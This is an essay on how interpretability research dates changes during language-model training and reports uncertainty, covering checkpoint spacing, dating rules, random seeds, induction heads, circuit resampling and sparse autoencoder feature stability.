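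Wider checkpoint spacing can hide the order in which the two features appear, because the order is unknown if both appear between the same two checkpoints. A lag of 2,000 steps falls entirely inside a gap of 10,000 steps about 80% of the time. With checkpoints 5,000 steps apart, only four runs in the example show an order, which is too few for a two-sided sign-flip test to reach significance at the 5% level. The researcher should report the other two runs as undetermined. Counting them as support would be wrong, and dropping them without comment would make the order look more consistent than the data show.

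A large study of learning order illustrates how ties can matter. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured when nine language models from four families learned 91 simple and composite tasks. They used about 20 checkpoints per model, roughly 20 billion tokens apart, or about 9,500 steps for Pythia. The models learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. This is good evidence of a shared order, because the models differ in size and training data as well as in seed.

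Liu and colleagues also propose that simple tasks emerge no later than the composite tasks built from them. Ties count as agreement with this hypothesis, and coarse checkpoints produce more ties, so they make the hypothesis easier to confirm. If two unrelated tasks were each equally likely to emerge in any of four gaps between checkpoints, the first would emerge no later than the second 62.5% of the time. A composite task that never emerges also cannot count against the hypothesis. Reporting how often the simple task emerged first, tied or emerged later would show how much of the support comes from ties.

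The consistent order across models also depended on the criterion. Liu and colleagues found it when they used a fixed accuracy threshold, but not when they used a share of each model's best score on the task. A fixed threshold puts a task that improves slowly after one that improves quickly, even if both start improving at the same step.

*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* trained models of six sizes with three seeds each and tracked RankMe, an estimate of how many dimensions a representation effectively uses. In all 54 combinations of hard task, size and seed, RankMe changed before the model learned the task. These combinations come from 18 runs, so the 95% interval for the share of runs with this order starts at 81%, whereas it would start at 93% for 54 independent cases. The order is still very consistent, but it does not by itself connect the two events,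 because anything that always happens early in training will precede anything that always happens late. A stronger test is whether the model also learns the task earlier in runs where RankMe changes earlier.

Runs in which only one of the two changes occurs are also informative. If A appears and B never does, the run is compatible with A coming first. If B appears without A, then A cannot be necessary for B, even if A came first in every other run. An analysis restricted to runs with both changes would miss this counterexample.

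When two changes appear between the same two checkpoints, an intervention can provide evidence that one contributed to the other, which their dates cannot. Baherwani and colleagues found that certain attention patterns and the ability to repeat a string appeared in the same gap between checkpoints. An attention pattern specifies how much a head draws on each earlier token. They recorded each head's pattern in the first successful checkpoint, copied it into the checkpoint just before, and measured how much the probability of the correct token rose. Copying the patterns of the 16 most effective heads together recovered most of the improvement without changing any of the earlier checkpoint's weights. The earlier model therefore performed worse largely because it lacked these patterns, whichever change came first within those 1,000 steps.

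The effect size is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers chose the heads and measured the effect on the same text. The selected heads also vary between texts. In the largest model, for two texts from the repetition task, an average of 23% of the heads selected for either text were selected for both, compared with about 5% by chance.

To determine the order, a researcher needs to measure more often, but can do so during training without saving more checkpoints. Baherwani and colleagues did this in a later experiment with four seeds per condition, testing their models every ten steps. The runs ended at step 5,000, before any model had learned to repeat the string, so all the transition times for that task were right-censored.

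## How interpretability papers report uncertainty about training

Papers that report when a change occurs inside a network during training rarely give an uncertainty interval for the timing. The seven papers compared below are only a selection from the field. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the wider literature, including work on learning dynamics.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied when induction heads form. These heads continue repeated text by attending to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) followed simpler heads that attend to the previous token. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared a language model's features at different checkpoints.

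All seven papers present their findings as facts about how a kind of model trains, so their claims are about a training procedure. The last column gives the claim that each paper's runs can support.

| Study | Runs | Checkpoints per run | Rule for the date | What the error bars vary | Supported claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | 34 models, one run each | 200 for small models, 15 for large ones | Steepest part of a score for in-context learning | No interval for the date | Procedure for the change itself, run for its exact date |
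| *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* | 35 models, mostly one run per setting; three seeds in six settings | 30 for newly trained models | First bend of a three-piece line | Seeds | Procedure |
| Trott | Nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes | 16 | First sharp rise, averaged over thresholds | Seeds | Procedure |
| van der Wal and colleagues | Ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes | 154 | Change of state in a hidden Markov model | Seeds | Procedure |
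| Baherwani and colleagues | The same 50 runs | 154, of which a search tests about eight | Midpoint between last failure and first success | Seeds | Procedure, for one text |
| *Crosscoding Through Time* | Existing public runs | Two or three at a time | Which of the compared checkpoints use a feature | Fit of the feature dictionary | Run |
| Rahbar | One per model size | 19 | PELT | No interval for the date | Run, with no clear change |

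### The rule changes the date

Researchers use several rules to date a change from a curve. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider fit three connected straight lines to an initial plateau, a rise and a final plateau, and use the first bend as the date. They note that Chen and colleagues used the point of steepest slope in their study of how language models acquire syntax, and that other work used the first point where the curve crosses a threshold.

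These rules can disagree even without noise. Suppose a score stays flat until step 1,000, climbs in a straight line until step 3,000 and then levels off. The first bend is at step 1,000, and the score gets halfway at step 2,000. The slope is the same from step 1,000 to step 3,000, so with real data the date of the steepest slope would depend on noise.

The disagreement matters when researchers combine dates from different papers. Aoyama and colleagues' formula, described below, puts the first bend for induction heads in Pythia at roughly step 390. Trott finds that heads attending to the previous token typically appear between steps 512 and 2,000. The usual induction mechanism needs such a head in an earlier layer to supply information about the previous token, so the two dates, taken at face value, imply that the mechanism was complete before one of its parts appeared. More likely, the papers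 measure different stages of a rise, at checkpoints that are far apart. To establish the order, a researcher would have to apply one rule to both measures in the same runs.

### Induction heads and in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Early in training, this advantage grew abruptly in every model with more than one layer, and induction heads formed in the same period. They describe the two changes as occurring at "precisely the same point".

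The precision of this coincidence depends on the model. The small models trained for about 10 billion tokens, with a snapshot every 50 steps. Their change occurred between about one and three billion tokens, which covers roughly 40 snapshots, so the coincidence is informative. The large models had snapshots at powers of two. For most of them, consecutive snapshots came at 2.15, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, and only the one at 4.3 billion lies in the window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens that the paper highlights. For these models, "precisely the same point" should therefore read "within the same doubling of training". The paper warns that coincidence among 15 snapshots is weaker evidence.

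The researchers used the slope of the in-context learning score to choose the window. Any curve rises a lot where it is steepest, so the finding that over 75% of in-context learning forms inside the window follows partly from that choice. The finding about induction heads does not, because the researchers didn't use the induction-head score to choose the window.

The learning-rate schedule may also have an influence. In the small models, the warm-up ended at 1.5 billion tokens, during the period of the change. The warm-up cannot be a sufficient cause, because one-layer models did not show the change. It is harder to tell from these runs whether it affects when the change happens. Aoyama and colleagues' models help show this, because their warm-up lasted only about 10 million tokens. With batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, their formula gives about 46 million tokens as the point when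 induction heads form, long after the warm-up.

All models trained on a given dataset received the same examples in the same order. The change recurred across many model sizes, with and without feed-forward layers, and on a second dataset, which consisted of books. This is good evidence that the training procedure produces the change in a broad class of transformers. Because each model was trained only once, the results provide less evidence about how much the point in training when the change occurs varies between seeds.

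### A formula for the date

Aoyama and colleagues asked whether the training settings predict when induction heads form. They trained models with 50, 125 and 350 million weights and added six Pythia models. A regression on 35 models gave

*U* = *e*^13.26/(*B*^0.37 × *C*^0.62),

where *U* is the number of steps, *B* the number of sequences per batch and *C* the number of tokens per sequence. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of steps by about 23%. It also raises the number of tokens processed by then by about 55%, so a larger batch makes induction heads appear earlier on one axis and later on the other.

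Most settings had a single run, which is not a serious flaw for this claim because the regression's standard errors reflect the scatter around the fitted formula, including that from differences between seeds. The design would fail if all the runs shared some peculiarity, such as an unusual stretch of training text.

The claim that the date is "agnostic to model size" is too strong. The estimated exponent for model size is −0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.130 to 0.125. The largest model has about 140 times as many weights as the smallest, so within this interval it could need anywhere from about half to nearly twice as many steps. The data rule out a strong dependence on size but not a moderate one. Trott found that previous-token heads appear somewhat earlier in larger models, which is compatible with this result.

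Aoyama and colleagues varied the share of training passages that contained repeated word pairs and concluded that this changed how steeply induction heads develop but not when they start. The rank correlation between that share and when they started developing was −0.64 (p = 0.12), which is fairly strong but comes from about seven settings. The experiment therefore did not establish whether the share affects timing.

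The date varied little across three seeds in each of six settings. With so few runs, however, an interval of 1.96 standard errors covers the true average only 81% of the time. Checkpoint spacing may also hide some variation, since checkpoints between 10 and 100 million tokens are 10 million tokens apart. It is plausible that the seed barely affects the date, but three runs are too few to estimate the spread reliably.

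### When, but not where

Trott used nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights. At each checkpoint, Trott measured how much attention each head gave to the previous token in ten short stories, and recorded the highest value among the heads. All 36 runs followed similar curves, but the heads' positions varied more. In the smallest model, for example, the strongest heads ended up in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

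This supports a claim about the procedure, because the seeds are real repetitions of it. Only two of the 16 checkpoints, at steps 512 and 1,000, lie in the range where Trott expects the heads to appear, so "consistent in when" means consistent to within about a factor of two in step number. A run that changed at step 600 and one that changed at step 950 would look the same at these checkpoints.

The measure started rising earlier, rose more steeply and peaked higher in larger models. This may be partly because it is a maximum over heads. Larger models have more heads, and the maximum of more values tends to be higher, even if individual heads develop in the same way. Comparing the average of a fixed number of randomly chosen heads would remove that advantage.

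Trott also compared the curves of every pair of models. The average correlation was 0.99 between models of the same size trained with different seeds and 0.95 between models of different sizes, but curves that share a trend correlate strongly in any case. The regression that explains these correlations also understates the uncertainty, because it treats 630 pairs from only 36 runs as independent observations.

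Trott cites work by Tigges and colleagues, who traced several circuits through Pythia's training and found similar trajectories in models of different sizes. Agreement between sizes is useful evidence, but it cannot replace training runs with different random seeds, because models of different sizes may change together when they share training data and a schedule.

### Evidence that needs no interval

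An interval describes how precisely a study measured something. Interventions are a more direct way to test whether an induction head causally contributes to in-context learning.

Olsson and colleagues removed single attention heads from trained models more than 50,000 times and measured how the predictions changed. In small models without feed-forward layers, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads, from the start of the change to the end of training. They had no such experiments for their large models and correctly describe that part of the evidence as correlational, so their claims hold as worded.

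They also changed the architecture. Attention compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token. In the modified models, every key could mix in the key of the token before it, which makes an induction head possible in a single layer. Ordinary one-layer models never developed much in-context learning, while modified ones did. This difference is close to all-or-nothing, so it is convincing even with few runs. Modified two-layer models changed earlier in training than ordinary ones, but the strength of that evidence depends more on how much the timing varies between seeds. The later three-seed experiments suggest that it varies little, which makes the result more credible than it was in 2022.

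*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) repeated an intervention at many checkpoints. In a trained two-layer model, cutting the direct connection between the first layer's heads and the output lowered accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%. The same cut hurt performance more earlier in training, so the first layer's direct contribution had faded by the end. Repeated interventions show when a component matters, which probe accuracy can't show because it measures only whether information is present. The measured effects still need uncertainty intervals, and they describe only one run unless the researcher repeats the experiment with new seeds.

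Theory can also support a claim about when a structure emerges during training. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a minimal task and a simplified transformer, training stays within 19 dimensions of the weight space. In experiments, three of these dimensions accounted for the induction head. Within those three dimensions, the time until the head emerges grows with the square of the context length.

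Doubling the context should therefore roughly quadruple the time, whereas in Aoyama and colleagues' formula it reduces the number of steps by about 35%. The two results need not conflict. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar disagreement with a study of a recall task. In natural text, a longer context speeds up learning by supplying more tokens per step and more repeated word pairs, but it also slows learning by putting more distractors between a token and its earlier occurrence. A minimal task can isolate the second effect. The proof holds in its setting, but experiments are needed to determine which effect dominates in a language model.

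### Circuits that change with the inputs

A circuit is a small part of a network to which researchers attribute one behaviour. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) tested how much circuits depend on the inputs used to find them. They studied GPT-2 small and two one-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.2 on three tasks, including subject-verb agreement.

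The method they tested gives every connection, or edge, a score for its effect on the output, averages the scores over a set of inputs and keeps the most important edges as the circuit. They drew 100 bootstrap samples of the inputs and repeated the whole search on each. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The average index was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their edges.

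The instability starts with variation between individual inputs. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across inputs was typically about half the mean. With a fast approximation, it often exceeded the mean. If the standard deviation is about equal to the mean, averaging over 100 inputs leaves a standard error of about 10% of the mean. That is precise enough for a strong edge, but an edge near the cut-off will appear in only some of the circuits.

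The average index was 0.790 for new datasets from the same generator and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. New data changed the circuits less than resampling the old data did, which is odd because new data should vary at least as much. Differences in dataset size might explain this. The figure of 0.561 therefore shows that circuits can be unstable, but it is not a constant to apply elsewhere. The choice of method could matter even more. In one Llama model, one variant of the method found a circuit whose index with the median circuit was only 0.086.

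Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap samples, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. A fixed threshold is harder for small circuits to meet, because each differing edge lowers their index more. If two circuits have seven edges each and share six, their index is 6/8, or 0.75, which is below the minimum. Several circuits in the study were about that small.

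The three models stayed fixed throughout, so the results contain no information about other seeds, but they are still useful for studying training. Suppose a researcher finds circuits at steps 10,000 and 20,000 with an index of 0.56 between them. If resampling inputs at step 10,000 alone also gives 0.56, the comparison is no evidence that the circuit changed. As with test sentences, using the same resampled inputs at both checkpoints makes the comparison more precise.

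### Confidence sequences for interventions

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses the uncertainty of intervention experiments. In a typical experiment, researchers copy some activations from one input into the model's run on another and measure how much of the original behaviour this restores, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score depends on which inputs and interventions they sample. Asiaee asks researchers to specify the distributions of inputs and interventions in advance, because changing either one changes the claim.

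For a fixed number *n* of independent tests, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval without assuming any particular distribution. Its half-width at 95% confidence is

√(log(2/0.05)/(2*n*)).

A half-width of 0.05 takes 738 tests, but the guarantee no longer holds if the results are checked repeatedly. Asiaee's simplest confidence sequence remains valid under repeated checking because it spreads the 5% error probability over all possible stopping times. It takes about 4,200 tests to reach the same half-width. A more elaborate version adapts to the observed variance and reduced the number of tests by a factor of 10 to 30 in Asiaee's experiments.

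Researchers often concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. If they mix these with draws from the original distribution and give the over-represented interventions less weight, the method still gives an estimate for the original distribution.

The method would transfer easily to a series of checkpoints. Dividing the 5% error probability among all 154 Pythia checkpoints while keeping the intervals the same size raises the number of tests needed per checkpoint from 738 to 1,745. But the network at each checkpoint is fixed and only the inputs and interventions are sampled, so no number of tests would show whether another seed develops the same mechanism.

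### Circuits with a guarantee

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to remove the instability instead of measuring it. Their method works with any algorithm that finds a circuit from a set of examples:

1. Delete each example at random with probability *p*, and run the algorithm on the rest.
2. Repeat this, for example 1,000 times, and count how often each component appears in the circuit.
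3. Certify a component as part of the circuit if the data show that its probability of appearing exceeds a threshold *τ*, and as outside the circuit if its probability of being absent does.
4. Make no decision about the remaining components, and leave them out.

With 99.9% confidence, adding, removing or replacing up to *r* examples would not change any certified decision, where *r* is log(1.5 − *τ*)/log *p*, rounded down. For images, the researchers used *p* = 0.6 and *τ* = 0.95, which protects against one edit. For one language task with 100 prompts, they used *p* = 0.99, which protects against 59 edits but keeps only one prompt per repetition on average. The resulting circuit contains only components that the algorithm selects almost regardless of which prompts it is given.

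On ordinary photographs, leaving out undecided components made the certified circuits about half the size of the standard ones and increased how often they preserved the correct classification from 83% to 95%.

The paper also reports stability "across random seeds", which readers could easily mistake for stability across training runs. The researchers ran the random deletions with 40 seeds on the same image classifier and found an average overlap of 0.973 between the resulting circuits. This overlap shows that 1,000 repetitions are enough to make the procedure reproducible, but it doesn't show whether a retrained classifier would contain the same circuit.

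The three possible outcomes are useful for claims about training. If a component is certified as outside the circuit at one checkpoint and inside it at a later one, a few changed examples cannot explain the difference. A move from undecided to certified inside is much weaker evidence of change, because the component may have been in the circuit all along.

### Features that change with the seed

Many recent studies describe representations with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and reconstructs each activation from a few of them. Its weights are initialized randomly, with a seed separate from the language model's.

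To compare dictionaries from two seeds, researchers match each feature to its most similar counterpart. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses three scores that follow work by Paulo and Belrose. The first is the average cosine similarity of the best matches, where 1 means the same direction. The second is the share of features with a match above 0.7. The third and strictest requires that the direction that detects a feature and the direction that reconstructs it both match the same counterpart, each with a similarity above 0.7.

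Agreement across seeds depends strongly on the autoencoder's sparsity setting. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that about 64% of features were stable across seeds at a setting of 64, 56% at 128 and almost none at 256. Six statistics from a single autoencoder predicted which features were stable, ranking the stable feature higher in about 87% of pairs of one stable and one unstable feature. Researchers can therefore screen features without fitting many autoencoders.

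Unstable features may still reflect something real. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that they rarely reappear individually but together span nearly the same space under every seed. The autoencoders seem to divide that space along different axes, so "this subspace appeared during training" would be a safer claim about these features than "this feature appeared".

Features with similar directions can also have different effects on the model's output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting both how many matched pairs have a high cosine similarity and how many change the output in the same way.

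These results matter for any study that fits a separate autoencoder at every checkpoint. If only 64% of features reappear when the autoencoder is retrained with a new seed on the same checkpoint, finding 64% of them at the next checkpoint is no evidence that the model changed. *Crosscoding Through Time* avoids this problem by fitting one dictionary to several checkpoints. Each feature has a separate strength at every checkpoint, which indicates whether the checkpoints share it. He and colleagues also use dictionaries that span Pythia's training. In their comparison, an autoencoder fitted to the final checkpoint failed on early ones, and 32 separate autoencoders gave no common list of features to track across checkpoints.

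Both studies used several seeds to check how well their dictionaries reconstruct the model. He et al. found almost no difference between seeds, which is reassuring about reconstruction but does not show that the features are stable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compared four variants of an autoencoder under three seeds. Reconstruction scores ranked the variants identically every time, while some other scores gave no consistent ranking. For a test that probes with the single best feature, the autoencoder's seed accounted for 71% of the variance and fluctuation between training snapshots for 24%, leaving about 5% for differences between the variants.

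A feature's date can therefore depend on the dictionary as well as on the model. To account for both, a researcher would fit several dictionaries to each of several training runs and date the feature with each dictionary. Averaging over dictionaries within each run gives one date per run, and the spread of these dates across runs then supports a claim about the training procedure.

| Tool | Randomness it covers | Randomness it leaves out |
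|---|---|---|
| Resampled circuits (Méloux and colleagues) | Choice of inputs | The model's seed |
| Confidence sequences (Asiaee) | Choice of inputs and interventions, with repeated checking | The model's seed |
| Certified circuits (Anani and colleagues) | A limited number of edits to the examples, and the random deletions | The model's seed, and larger changes to the examples |
| Cross-seed agreement of features | The autoencoder's seed | The model's seed, and usually the choice of text |

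The Multi-Bootstrap, by contrast, resamples the model's seed along with the test items, but it needs many trained models.

### When retraining is unaffordable

Few laboratories can train a large language model five times to measure the uncertainty in the step at which one change occurs. Trott considers the objection that seeds and checkpoints are unavailable for most models, and replies that difficulty does not make a question less important. That is right, but studies of a single training run can still answer several questions well.

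A single training run can be enough evidence for some claims, most clearly claims about a particular model that people use. Interventions on that model's checkpoints, with uncertainty intervals computed over inputs, can fully support a claim about when it acquired a dangerous capability. One run can also refute a general claim, such as that a capability always requires an induction head.

With a fixed amount of compute, it may also be better to train models in different settings than to repeat the same one. If Aoyama and colleagues had trained one setting 29 times, they would have learned its average date precisely, but not how batch size and context length affect it. Olsson and colleagues' range of architectures supported their argument better than 34 seeds of one architecture would have. However, using the runs this way leaves the spread within each setting unknown.

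Researchers can check a change that happens early in training on more seeds without repeating the full run. Olsson and colleagues estimate that induction heads form 1% to 2% of the way through training in large models. Running five more seeds through the first 3% would take about 15% of the compute of one full run, so the compute needed for a full run is a poor reason to study such changes with only one seed.

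For late changes, smaller models can give a rough idea of the spread, although size may alter it, as it did in the Pythia runs. Another option is to restart the large run several times from a checkpoint before the change, each time with a new data order. The restarts would show how much the later data affects when the change occurs. However, they all inherit the same weights, so their spread leaves out any variation due to the original seed before that checkpoint.
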